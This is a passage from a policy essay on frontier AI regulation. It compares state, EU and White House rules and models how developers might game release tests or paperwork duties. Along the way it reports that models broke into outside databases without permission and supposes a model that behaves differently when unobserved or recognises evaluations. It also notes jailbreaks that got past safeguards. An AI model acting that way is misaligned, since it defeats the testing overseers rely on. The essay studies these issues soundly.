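The answer is the same in New York, although an earlier version of RAISE would have barred releases that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The present law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets one condition on deployment. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state until it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the regulator's costs. The statement covers the company's names, addresses, principal owners and contacts, so Alder could meet the condition without testing anything. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day.

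SB 315 also appears to allow the release. The bill summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* lists frameworks, transparency reports, incident reports and audits, with rules on auditors' access and publishing audit results, but no ban on releasing a dangerous model. The bill would make it harder for Alder to conceal what it had done.

The European Union goes further. Its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, offers developers a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signing is voluntary, but the Act also binds companies that don't sign. Like SB 53, the Code's safety and security chapter requires a framework, risk assessments, a report on each model and incident reports. Signatories must also define levels of risk in advance, decide which they will accept and allow a margin for error. They may develop, sell or use a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. Otherwise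 they must add safeguards, restrict the model or withhold it, and then assess it again.

If Alder signed the Code and found that its model posed an unacceptable risk, it would break its commitments by releasing the model. This part of the Code therefore works as a release gate, though Alder would set the criteria for acceptable risk and judge whether the model met them. The EU's AI Office receives the report on the model around the time of launch, and the company does not need the Office's approval to launch. But the Office can challenge the company's criteria, and the European Commission can require a company to restrict or withdraw a model. Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to fine developers under the Act.

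| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE | Illinois SB 315 | EU Code, safety chapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 | Published July 2025; fines under the Act since August 2026 |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Outside checks | None required | None required | Annual compliance audit from 2028 | Outside evaluation of the model, with exceptions |
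| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under the Act |
| Bars a release the developer knows is dangerous | Only if its own framework does | Only if its own framework does | Apparently only if its own framework does | Yes, by criteria the developer sets |

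The Illinois penalties and start date come from Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, which adds that only the state's attorney general can enforce the law. The three American statutes are similar enough that a large developer could probably meet most of their requirements with one set of documents.

### The White House Accord

The federal version of a process duty has no legal force. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies signed what the White House calls the Accord on Super Intelligence, using its term for AI in general. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. It has four layers: technical controls, an internal team to monitor them, independent audits and oversight by the board. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu,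 2026) summarizes part of what the companies agreed to as "police yourselves". *Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* (Free Press Journal, 2026) reports that the accord is "morally binding" and leaves room for later legislation.

The accord set no dates, but the companies agreed on some in early December. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX are each to form a safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and they will "aim" to have had an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

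The auditors are due to arrive a month before the standards they might use, and they have no set date for finishing. If Alder had signed, it could miss every deadline without paying a fine. The accord does commit companies to outside audits sooner than Illinois requires, and it involves the board, which could refuse to approve a launch. Whether any board would refuse depends on standards the companies had not yet written in early December.

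### SB 53's first year

In November 2026, just over a year after Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53, the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, published a long study of the law, *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026). The study explains the law as a response to a dilemma. If legislators regulate too early, they may lock in rules that don't work, and if they wait, they may leave the public exposed. SB 53 is meant to produce the evidence needed to write better rules. It lets companies design their own safety practices but requires them to disclose the evidence behind those practices, and public bodies check the companies' claims. The study traces this approach to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Newsom commissioned.

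By this standard, the first year was at best a beginning. The risks became easier to see, as models found unknown software flaws and got into outside databases without permission. Yet Singer and colleagues still list basic questions about how to run the law, such as which companies it should cover, how detailed their frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports. They say California needs to strengthen its ability to evaluate models and make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. These critics are sympathetic to the law, and several have ties to the people who run it or must obey it. One now works at the Office of Emergency Services and another at Anthropic.

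The public can't yet judge the reporting system because incident reports, summaries of internal risks and whistleblowers' reports are exempt from California's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services publishes its first anonymised summary of incidents in January 2027, when the attorney general's first summary of whistleblower reports is also due. Until then, outsiders have the companies' frameworks and system cards, many of which they were publishing before the law required them to.

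### Planning laws in other industries

Other industries offer better evidence on whether firms act differently when they have to write plans. Around 1990, several American states began requiring factories to study their use of toxic chemicals and write plans for reducing pollution. Most of these laws, including the one in Massachusetts, did not require factories to follow their plans. Bennear (2007), in *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?*, tested whether the laws reduced pollution anyway.

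Bennear used the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal register in which factories report how much of each listed chemical they release. The study followed about 31,000 manufacturing plants over time, comparing those in the 14 states that had planning laws to those elsewhere. Tracking changes at the same plants helps separate the effect of a law from lasting differences between plants, such as their industry or location. Plants under a planning law cut their releases by roughly 30 percent more than the others, and they were more likely to adopt measures that prevented pollution at its source. The effect lasted about six years and then faded.

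This is a large effect for laws that mostly demanded paperwork, though the plants reported the figures themselves. A plant has to report a chemical only if it uses more than a set amount, so one that drops just below the threshold can seem to have stopped polluting. Bennear estimated in *What Do We Really Know?* (2008) that such cases could account for up to 40 percent of the apparent decline in Massachusetts.

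The effect may have faded because factories made the easy savings first and then ran out of them. Writing a plan might likewise help Alder find a few cheap improvements, such as having its monitoring program analyze a customer's conversations together, but it wouldn't make Alder more willing to pay for expensive ones.

Since 1991, California has required most employers to have a written programme for preventing injuries. *An Evaluation of the California Injury and Illness Prevention Program* (Mendeloff et al., 2012) compared injury rates before and after state inspections. When inspectors cited a firm for failing at specific tasks, such as training workers or investigating accidents, injuries fell by more than 20 percent over the next two years. Most citations were for not having the written programme, and the study found no comparable improvement after those. Firms cited for specific failures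 may have differed in other ways, but the pattern suggests that inspectors prevent more injuries by checking whether firms carry out these tasks than by checking whether they have a written programme.

An Illinois auditor could ask Alder for its framework in an afternoon, but that would probably achieve little. Watching Alder's staff repeat a sample of the 500 attempted attacks would take much longer and would at least show whether they know how to find weaknesses.

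### Documents instead of safety

Critics of process duties fear that companies will get better at producing documents without making their models safer. A company that writes its own plan has a reason to keep it vague, because a vague promise is hard to break. It can also set standards it already meets, and its staff may spend their time completing checklists that have little to do with the danger.

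The Midas Project, a campaign group that tracks AI companies' promises, has collected cases that bear this out. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes one involving OpenAI. In February 2026 the company released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model with "High" ability in cybersecurity. OpenAI's framework seemed to require safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour at that level. In the introduction to the system card, OpenAI said it was activating the associated safeguards, but on page 29 it conceded that they might not appear to meet the framework's standard. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the requirement applied only to models that could also act independently over long periods, an ability it had no robust way to test. Two outside critics, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, considered the wording unambiguous.

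A dispute involving Google that month was about what counts as a new model. Google's framework calls for new evaluations when an update adds meaningful new capabilities. An updated version of Gemini 3's Deep Think mode scored 84.6 percent on a test of abstract reasoning, while Gemini 3 Pro scored 31.1 percent. Google told the Midas Project that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. It later added that it had run further tests and found the model safe to launch. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think users had already been running the new model.

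xAI had a numerical threshold, which left less room for argument. The framework it published in August 2025 barred the release of any model that lied more than 50 percent of the time on a test called MASK. A week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9 percent, and explained that the threshold didn't apply to a model built for coding.

Gallagher was looking for failures, so we can't infer from four companies' worst moments how often companies keep their promises. Still, SB 53 could in principle apply to a case like any of these three, because a company that breaks its own framework violates the law. The attorney general would have to win an argument about what the framework meant, usually after the launch. Even then, the penalty might not matter much. Anthropic was reportedly approaching $20 billion a year in revenue in spring 2026. At that rate, it would take in enough to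 cover the maximum penalty for one violation in less than half an hour.

The law is harder to apply in Anthropic's case, because the company may not have broken any promise. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law. Gallagher calls this document much thinner than the company's Responsible Scaling Policy and says it defines levels of risk without attaching binding safeguards to them. The detailed commitments stayed in the voluntary policy. Only the framework has legal force, and Anthropic would probably do well in an audit against it.

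Yet Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranked Anthropic first overall, partly for its "comparatively established safety framework". Anthropic may well take more care than its legal document requires. But if the top-ranked company sees reason to limit its binding promises, a regulator should expect the others to do the same. The ban on misleading statements offers some protection, since it covers anything a developer says about managing catastrophic risk, including in a voluntary policy. It would bar Anthropic from falsely claiming to follow its voluntary policy, but not from openly changing it.

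### What the records are for

Defenders of process duties can reply that the Midas Project found these cases by reading what the companies had published. Nobody could have accused OpenAI of falling short of its framework, or read page 29 of the system card, if those documents had not been published. Some of this disclosure was voluntary, but SB 53 makes it compulsory, so a company can no longer avoid embarrassment by publishing less than its competitors.

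A developer's records can also be used as evidence against it in court. Suppose criminals use Alder's model to shut down a hospital's computers, and the hospital sues Alder for negligence. The hospital must show that Alder took less care than a reasonable developer would have. Alder might argue that nobody could have foreseen the attack, but its own assessment shows that 15 of 500 test attacks succeeded, and a memo notes that most of those were spread over several conversations, as the real one was. If an email then shows that a manager decided to launch before anyone fixed the monitoring program, Alder will struggle to convince a jury. A clause in SB 53 preserves rights and remedies under other laws. The New York State Senate's text has a similar clause, although it gives private parties no right to sue over a breach of the act itself.

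This prospect might change Alder's behaviour more than a $1 million penalty would, since the damages could be far larger. But the hospital first has to find out which model the criminals used, and Alder's lawyers may tell staff to put less in writing, which the law can't easily detect. Careful records can also help Alder, because it could tell the jury that it published a framework, followed every step and disclosed the 97 percent. A good process is evidence of reasonable care even when it fails to prevent the harm, so impressive paperwork may protect a company better than it protects the public.

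Process duties also suit risks that nobody can yet measure, as Coglianese and Lazer's argument for planning rules implies. If a legislature had required models to pass a cyberattack test before release a few years ago, it might have chosen one that every new model now fails, or one that every model passes. Gallagher reports that, for much the same reason, the policy analyst Dean Ball considers it arguably a strength that SB 53 is not prescriptive. (Ball, who advised on the Carnegie study, now works at OpenAI.) Under a duty to look for risks, Alder's staff could report in an assessment that the model behaves differently when there are signs that nobody is watching, long before anyone agrees on how to score this.

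That argument is weaker for dangers that companies have already learned to measure. Alder has counted how many networks its model can break into and how many attacks its safeguards miss. If it releases the model anyway, Alder will learn little from another assessment, and nobody has the power under SB 53 to delay the release.

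## What each rule rewards a developer for doing

Around 1990, Americans were arguing about whether to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters thought teachers would work harder. Opponents thought they would drill the skills on the exam and neglect creative thinking, which the exam didn't measure. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) showed that the opponents could be right, even about teachers who respond strongly to money. A worker with several tasks has limited attention, and a bonus for one task draws attention away from the rest. A safety rule can likewise draw an AI developer's attention away from work the rule doesn't reward.

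### The cheapest way to comply

Suppose Alder can spend money on two things before a safety test. Real safety work makes the model safer and adds one point per unit to its score. Polishing, such as training the model to refuse the exact phrasings that testers like to use, adds two points per unit but makes the model no safer. With a units of safety work and b units of polishing, the score is a + 2b. Each unit of either costs 1, and the pass mark is 8.

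Alder could pass by spending 8 units on real work. But polishing earns more points for the same money, so the cheapest way to pass is to spend 4 units on polishing and none on real work (b = 4, a = 0). This leaves the model no safer than before.

Suppose instead that Alder faces a process duty and must document 8 units of safety effort. Real work costs 1 per unit, while paperwork that looks like real work costs 0.5. Alder can comply most cheaply by filing 8 units of paperwork and doing no real work.

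| | Cost of complying honestly | Cost of gaming | Safety gained by gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release gate, pass mark of 8 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| Process duty, 8 documented units | 8 | 4 | 0 |

These numbers are invented, and different numbers would favour one rule over the other. If polishing added only half a point per unit, real work would be the cheapest way to pass. Similarly, no one would fake records if faking them cost as much as doing the work they describe. Before adopting a test, a regulator should therefore find out how much it costs to raise the score without making the model safer.

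Either rule can leave the model less safe than no rule would. Suppose Alder's safety team has time for 6 units of work and, with no rule, would spend all of it on real work. That would score only 6 at the gate, so to pass, the team has to move 2 units of its time to polishing, which gives 4 + (2 × 2) = 8 points but only 4 units of safety. Under the process duty, the team would do 4 units of real work and spend the rest of its time writing up 4 more that never happened, so safety again falls from 6 to 4.

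Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that the best contract for some jobs has no bonus. In one of their examples, a bonus for finishing a house renovation on time would draw the builder away from attention to detail and helpful advice, which the owner values but can't measure. If that unmeasured work is essential and the builder will do a fair amount of it anyway, the owner should pay a fixed price. The same reasoning would support having no rule for Alder, but only if Alder would do enough safety work without one. That is doubtful, since most of the harm from an attack falls on people who are not Alder's customers.

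Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest giving the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another. Alder could have one team prepare for the gate and another, with its own budget, look for dangers that no test covers. The law could require the second team, though it would be hard to check how well the team worked.

Polishing a model for the test is wasteful even when it misleads nobody about which model is safest. An article in Education Next describes a hypothetical testing programme that leads every school to spend three weeks on test preparation. The scores may still rank the schools correctly, but those weeks go to activities that build few lasting skills. A pass mark makes the problem worse, because if every AI company polished equally, the ranking would stay the same but all the scores would rise, and some unsafe models would pass.

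### When gaming stops paying

Gaming saves Alder 4 under either rule. If the regulator catches it with probability p and imposes a penalty F, the expected penalty is pF, and gaming is unprofitable once pF exceeds 4. The penalty therefore has to exceed 40 if the regulator catches one case in ten, or 8 if it catches half.

Whether gaming a rule pays depends heavily on the size of the penalty. California's SB 53 caps the penalty at $1 million per violation, so if Alder could save $5 million through a single violation, it would come out ahead even if the state always caught it. Under the EU's AI Act, a company with $20 billion in annual turnover could be fined up to $600 million. If the Commission imposed the maximum, gaming the rule to save $5 million would stop being profitable once the chance of detection reached about 1 percent.

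Under a gate, p depends mainly on whether the regulator can tell a safer model from a polished one. It can test the model on attacks the developer has never seen. If Alder's safeguards stop 496 of 500 familiar attacks but only 430 of 500 fresh ones, the regulator has good reason to suspect polishing. It can also test again after release, when it knows more about what real attackers try. But however often the regulator detects polishing, F is zero unless the law forbids it or lets the regulator revoke the pass.

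Under a process duty, p depends on whether someone compares the records with the work. An auditor could check whether Alder's computing bills match the tests it reported. Employees can also raise p by reporting fabricated records, if the law protects them when they do. A shallow assessment is harder to punish than a fabricated one, because Alder's staff could spend an afternoon on work that needed a month and still describe it accurately.

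Private regulators might also raise p. Clark and Hadfield propose that governments set the required outcomes and make companies buy oversight from competing private regulators. *Both eyes open* (2023) models when such a market would succeed. Competition is meant to lead to better ways of detecting unsafe development, but whether it does depends on what the private regulators are paid for.

A government could instead raise F, but this has drawbacks too. *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020) studies sanctions in a model of an AI race and finds that overly strong punishment can discourage worthwhile innovation. A huge penalty will also frighten careful developers if regulators sometimes mistake honest work for gaming.

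### Better methods and the pass mark

The two rules differ more when a developer finds a better way to make models safe. Suppose Alder's staff invent a monitoring method that doubles the value of real safety work, so each unit adds two points to the score. Alder can now pass the gate honestly for 4, the same as the cost of polishing, so gaming saves nothing. Clark and Hadfield describe this as the theory behind outcome rules, which use a firm's expertise and its wish to cut costs to reach a public goal. But that wish also leads firms to polish when polishing is cheaper.

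A process duty that counts effort gives Alder no such reward, since it must still document 8 units of effort. If Alder uses the new method for all 8, the public gets twice as much safety, but the rule gives Alder no reason to invent the method. Actual process duties are less rigid. Alder could rewrite its framework around the new method and do less work, but it might not have to prove that the method was better.

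A gate also gives developers no reason to go far beyond the pass mark. Once Alder's safeguards block 99.2 percent of attacks against a requirement of 99, it can launch. Raising that to 99.9 percent would prevent seven in eight of the attacks that still succeed, but Alder would gain nothing under the gate for the extra expense. It might still aim slightly above 99 percent in case the next round of testing goes badly.

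Governments could also reward developers for doing more than the minimum. Arbel (2026), in *Catalytic Regulation*, proposes tax credits for safety research, preference in government purchasing and public awards. Arbel's model is a 1983 law that gave drug companies incentives to work on rare diseases. Hundreds of new drugs won approval after it passed. Arbel argues that tax credits can change how a rich company spends its next dollar, even if it doesn't need the money. OpenAI, Arbel says, promised a safety team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured but gave it only 1 to 2 percent.

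These rewards can be gamed too. A tax credit pays for documented effort, and Arbel acknowledges that it is hard to tell safety research from work that makes models more capable. Companies could claim the credit by relabeling work they were already planning. Arbel doubts that they would go to great lengths to divert a modest subsidy, but relabeling wouldn't require much effort.

Arbel thinks prestige is harder to fake and proposes publicly ranking companies by the safety problems they solve. But a ranking needs a score, which companies could also inflate. Arbel's evidence comes from workplace safety, where worksites in a federal recognition programme have injury rates about 50 percent below their industry averages. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the safest worksites probably had the most reason to apply.

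### Looking for danger and acting on it

*Declare and Justify* (2024) points out that developers don't know what a model can do until they test it, and sometimes not even then. A gate can reward a developer for not finding out. Suppose a model needs the stronger safeguards if it can break into ten or more of the 40 practice networks. Alder's thorough trial found that its model could break into 22. A quick trial, with only a few attempts at each network, might have found eight. Alder would have saved money on testing and avoided the stronger safeguards without making a false statement.

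Legislators can reverse this incentive by treating a model as dangerous until its developer has tested it thoroughly and found little evidence of danger, much as OpenAI did with Astra. A quick trial would then not help Alder, because it would count as weak evidence of safety.

A gate also gives companies a reason to develop the tests themselves. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) notes that they may prefer this to leaving the research to others, because it lets them shape the tests to their advantage. If Alder helped choose the 40 practice networks, for example, it could favour the kinds on which its model did worst. Some of the research would still be useful to everyone, but because of this risk the paper recommends that governments and philanthropists also support work on tests.

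Under a process duty, Alder breaks the law if it fails to look for dangers. The law does not penalise it for what it finds, whether it reports eight networks or 22. The findings may still drive away customers or help someone sue, which gives companies a reason to keep quiet when no law requires records. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) calls this a perverse incentive to suppress documentation of dangers. If every developer must keep records and outsiders can examine them, keeping quiet becomes risky, and a developer that knows of a danger comes under pressure to deal with it.

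But the pressure may not be enough. Suppose an assessment reveals a flaw that would cost 5 to fix. Under a process duty alone, Alder will fix it only if it expects to lose more than 5 in sales and lawsuits by leaving the flaw unfixed. Under a gate, Alder must fix the flaw if its model would otherwise fail the test. If the test doesn't cover the flaw, the gate gives Alder no reason to fix it or even to write it down.

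### When one company builds on another's model

Many customers will use Alder's model only through products they buy from companies that adapt it. A legislature might regulate those products instead of the model. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows how this could make the products less safe.

Their economic model has a general-purpose developer and a specialist that adapts its technology. Suppose the developer is Alder and the specialist is Cedar, which sells hospital software built on Alder's AI model. The regulator first announces the minimum level of safety, or floor, that each company must reach. The companies agree on how to divide the revenue. Alder then decides how safe to make the AI model, and Cedar decides how much safety to add. Either company can walk away, leaving both with nothing.

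In the simplest case, revenue equals the safety of the final product, and raising safety by x costs a company x². The two companies split the revenue equally. With no safety floor, each company adds safety until a little more would cost more than its half of the extra revenue. Each stops at 0.25, so the product has a safety level of 0.50. Each company receives 0.25 in revenue, pays 0.0625 and keeps 0.1875.

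Now the regulator sets a floor of 0.49 for Cedar and none for Alder. Alder can stop working on safety and leave Cedar to reach 0.49 alone. Cedar spends 0.2401 and receives 0.245, a small profit that is still better than walking away. Alder keeps 0.245, more than it earned before, and safety falls from 0.50 to 0.49.

Alder could do this only because the floor guarantees that Cedar will make up most of the difference. Without the floor, if Alder had contributed nothing, Cedar would have added only 0.25 and Alder's revenue would have collapsed.

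In the paper's worked example, the companies renegotiate the split after the regulator announces the floor. The general-purpose developer gets about 88 percent of the revenue and does half the safety work, while the specialist only breaks even. Safety again ends at 0.49. With these quadratic costs, Laufer and colleagues prove that some floor just below the unregulated level will backfire whenever both companies receive part of the revenue. They find the same effect in simulations where the companies also invest in performance. A floor at or above the unregulated level can't backfire in this way.

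Well-placed safety floors can raise both companies' profits and make the product safer. Suppose the regulator requires a safety level of 0.5 from Alder and 1 from the finished product. Each company adds 0.5 at a cost of 0.25 and receives 0.5 in revenue. Each keeps 0.25, up from 0.1875, and safety doubles.

The companies wouldn't reach that outcome through a promise alone. If Alder did its part, Cedar could add only 0.25 and keep 0.3125, leaving Alder with 0.125. Alder would foresee this and do less from the start. The floors let each company rely on the other, which may help explain why some companies ask for regulation.

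The result depends heavily on the assumption that customers pay more for a safer product. Hospitals would pay for software that protects their records, but they have much less reason to pay for safeguards that stop Alder's model from attacking someone else. If safety brought in no revenue, neither company would invest in it without a rule, so a weak floor couldn't reduce their investment. The result also assumes there is only one general-purpose developer, so Cedar can't switch to a more careful supplier.

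Above all, Laufer and colleagues assume that everyone can observe safety and that the regulator punishes every shortfall. If Alder could reach a measured 0.5 by polishing its test results, Cedar would be building on a model less safe than its score suggested. The floors would then guarantee both scores but not the safety they are meant to measure, which is the problem regulators started with.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) finds no backfiring in a model where one provider sells to several competing firms. A weak safety floor for those firms changes nothing, and a stricter one raises total investment in safety. Tsoy attributes the difference from Laufer and colleagues' results to how they model costs, competition and bargaining. The order of events may also matter. In Tsoy's model, the provider invests before it negotiates its fees, so neglecting safety leaves it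 with a worse product to sell.

Tsoy's model assumes perfect enforcement and covers everyday failures, such as toxic answers or bad advice, but not catastrophes. A very strict floor could drive the provider out of the market or lead firms to stop using its AI. Still, both models support regulating the developer as well as the companies that build on its work. Laufer and colleagues find that regulating both can achieve more than regulating either alone, and in Tsoy's model the provider may invest too little in safety because it doesn't receive the full benefit.

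### When being first is worth a lot

In a race, gaming saves Alder time as well as the cost of the work. Suppose honest work would delay Alder by three months, and releasing first is worth 20. Gaming is then worth 24 instead of 4. If the regulator catches a quarter of cases, the penalty has to exceed 96 to deter gaming, compared with 16 without the race. A fixed fine soon becomes too small as the value of releasing first rises. The power to take a gamed model off the market works better, because Alder's loss would rise with that value.

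A regulator may not be able to rely on penalties alone, even severe ones, when a developer's competitor is cutting corners. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had more than 300 people play a simplified race in pairs. In each round, a player could move one step safely or one and a half steps unsafely. Unsafe moves earned more immediately but raised the player's own risk of a setback at the end, up to 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group. Players in the 90 percent group took about as many unsafe steps as those in the 60 percent group. Players were more likely to choose an unsafe step after their opponent had just done so, and there was weaker evidence that they took more risks when behind. Fernández Domingos and Han found these patterns only after their preregistered hypotheses failed, and companies may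 not behave like players in a short game.

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models three AI companies that compete for a commercial prize while sharing the risk of a catastrophe. Each company gets the full benefit of its own speed but bears only part of the danger. In the main scenario, a company will accept another month of delay only if the delay reduces the danger 33 times as much as the three companies would require if they decided together. Most of the difference comes from the prize.

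One careful company therefore achieves much less than a rule for all three. In the same scenario, each company spends half its computing power on making AI more capable, and the assumed chance of catastrophe is 75 percent. If one company almost stops this research, its competitors cut theirs to 35 percent, and the risk falls to 57 percent. If a common rule holds all three to the same low level, the risk falls to 6 percent. The lone company achieves only 27 percent of the reduction that the common rule does. These figures illustrate a mechanism and aren't forecasts. When Gan starts from a 25 percent risk, competition for the prize explains less of the difference between racing and a common rule.

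Gan also finds that companies can offset required safety work by going faster. When each must devote 25 percent of its computing power to safety instead of 5 percent, they raise their research on capabilities from 50 to 75 percent. The risk still falls, from 75 percent to about 54 percent, but by much less than under the common rule. Gan applies this to the White House Accord, whose controls and audits leave each company as free to speed up as before. Most process duties have the same weakness, because a developer can do the required work and still speed up.

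A release gate that binds everyone removes the commercial penalty for caution, at least up to the pass mark. Companies would still race, because the first to pass gets the reward for being first, and that makes quick ways of passing, including polishing, more valuable. Gan's common rule limits research itself, while a gate that covers only public release would let Alder and a rival, Birch, keep racing on unreleased models.

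A gate that binds only some companies can do harm. Suppose that without a gate, Alder would launch first with a model that blocks 97 percent of misuse attempts. If criminals made 1,000 attempts, 30 would succeed. Now suppose a gate delays Alder until its model blocks 99 percent, but Birch is exempt and launches an equally capable model that blocks 90 percent. If 300 of the attempts move to Birch, 30 of those succeed, along with seven of the 700 at Alder. The gate has made Alder's model safer but raised the total number of successful attempts from 30 to 37. In this example, the gate does more harm than good if more than about 22 percent of the attempts move to Birch.

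Birch might be exempt because it is based abroad, publishes its model's weights or earns too little revenue. A process duty with the same exemptions would probably send fewer customers and criminals to Birch, since it needn't delay Alder's launch. It would also let Alder leave its safeguards at 97 percent.

Process duties can also affect a race by letting companies see what their competitors are doing. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms whose capabilities can outrun the available safety knowledge, creating a risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits. When that risk is low, the firms race. When it is high enough, they can't both keep racing in equilibrium, and they may hold back without a regulator. In between, either outcome is possible. Restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide their newest models, because a firm that resumes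 racing can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

SB 53 requires summaries of internal risks, but they aren't public, so they do little to reassure a competitor. Publishing more about unreleased models might make restraint easier, but it would also show some companies that they had fallen behind. Players in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment seemed to take more risks in that position.

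## What a passed safety test can and cannot show

A pass means less if the developer trained the model just to score well on the test. But even if a developer avoids this, runs every test as thoroughly as it can and reports all the results, a pass still leaves a good deal of doubt about what the model will do once people are using it.

### What 1,000 clean runs prove

Suppose Alder's staff run the maintenance-job test, the one with the stray administrator's password, 1,000 times, and the model never uses the password without permission. That doesn't show it never will, because a model that misbehaves only rarely could easily pass all 1,000 runs.

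If the model misuses the password with probability p in each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)^n. At a failure rate of 1 percent, the chance of 1,000 clean runs is about one in 23,000, so Alder can safely rule that rate out. It can't rule out a rate of 0.1 percent, which would give 1,000 clean runs 37 percent of the time. Statisticians usually rule out a failure rate if the chance of a clean result at that rate is below 5 percent, and solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 puts that cutoff at roughly 3/n. After 1,000 clean runs, Alder can say with 95 percent confidence only that its model's failure rate is below about 0.3 percent.

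If customers give the model 10 million such jobs, a rate of 0.3 percent would mean 30,000 unauthorised uses of a password. The true number might be zero, but the test can't distinguish between the two. To bring the limit down to ten failures in 10 million jobs, Alder would need 3 million clean runs.

Alder's pass on its safeguards is shaky for the same reason. The safeguards stopped 496 of 500 attempted attacks, above the legal minimum of 99 percent, but their true failure rate could be as high as 1.8 percent at the same level of confidence. Safeguards with a true failure rate of 1.5 percent would pass a test of this size about one time in four. A legislature that wanted 95 percent confidence that safeguards stop at least 99 percent of attacks would have to allow no more than one failure in 500 attempts.

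These calculations assume that the runs are independent. If Alder's staff wrote only 50 maintenance jobs and ran each one 20 times, and the model's behaviour depends mostly on the job, the effective sample size is closer to 50 than to 1,000, and the limit is closer to 6 percent.

They also assume that the test resembles real use, but real customers have stranger networks and vaguer instructions than Alder's staff are likely to invent. Attackers are a bigger problem because they don't choose their attempts at random. Someone who finds a prompt that defeats the safeguards will use it again and may share it. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025) describes tests by the AI Security Institute (AISI), the British body that evaluates frontier models. AISI's testers could get past the safeguards of every system they tried, but the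 time needed to find a general-purpose jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between model generations. That is real progress, but it also means that a team that gave up after an hour would probably have found no such jailbreak in the newer model.

A test close to launch can also come too late. Outside evaluators have often tested only a model's final version, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such a test could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which tests models for AI companies, adds that many risks depend as much on a company's controls as on the model. Alder's model could pass every test even if Alder failed to monitor half the places where its staff used it.

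### The chance that a passed model is dangerous

A regulator that rules on many models needs to know how likely a model that passes the test is to be dangerous. Doctors face the same problem when they screen people who seem healthy for a disease. The probability depends on what share of the tested models are dangerous, what share of the dangerous models the test catches (its catch rate) and what share of the safe models it passes.

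Suppose 1,000 models come up for approval and 100 of them are dangerous. The test catches 80 percent of the dangerous models, so 20 pass. It also passes 95 percent of the 900 safe models, or 855. Of the 875 models that pass, 20, or 2.3 percent, are dangerous. In general, the chance that a passed model is dangerous is d(1 − c) / [d(1 − c) + (1 − d)s], where d is the share of models that are dangerous, c is the share of dangerous models the test catches, and s is the share of safe models that pass.

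If the catch rate falls to 30 percent, 70 dangerous models pass along with the same 855 safe ones, and the chance that a model that passed is dangerous rises to 7.6 percent. The regulator might not notice, since it would still be blocking 75 models, 45 of them safe.

Whether 2.3 percent is low enough depends on how much harm a dangerous model does compared with the benefit of a safe one. Suppose releasing a safe model gives the public a benefit of 1 and releasing a dangerous one does harm H. Releasing every model that passes is then worthwhile only if 20 × H is less than 855, so H must be below about 43.

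| | No test | Test catches 80% | Test catches 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models released, out of 100 | 100 | 20 | 70 |
| Safe models released, out of 900 | 900 | 855 | 855 |
| Chance that a released model is dangerous | 10% | 2.3% | 7.6% |
| Release is worthwhile if H is below about | 9 | 43 | 12 |

The better test helps a lot here, while the weaker one is only slightly better than no test. But for a model that could help cause a catastrophe, H might be in the thousands. Even a pass on the better test would then not be enough to justify release, and the regulator would also need safeguards that limit the damage if the test is wrong.

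These rates are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. A hospital can estimate how often its scans are wrong by comparing them with the records of patients who later fell ill. This is harder to do for frontier models, because only a few companies build them and a dangerous model that passed might cause no visible harm for years. The share of dangerous models probably rises as models become more capable. If that share reached 30 percent, 8.3 percent of the models that passed the better test would be dangerous.

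A second test helps if it fails for different reasons from the first. If it catches 80 percent of the dangerous models that the first test missed, only four of the 100 pass both, and the chance that a passed model is dangerous falls to about 0.5 percent. If both tests miss the same models, the second adds almost nothing. That could easily happen if neither set of testers got the model to show what it could do, or if the model recognised both as tests.

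### Abilities the testers missed

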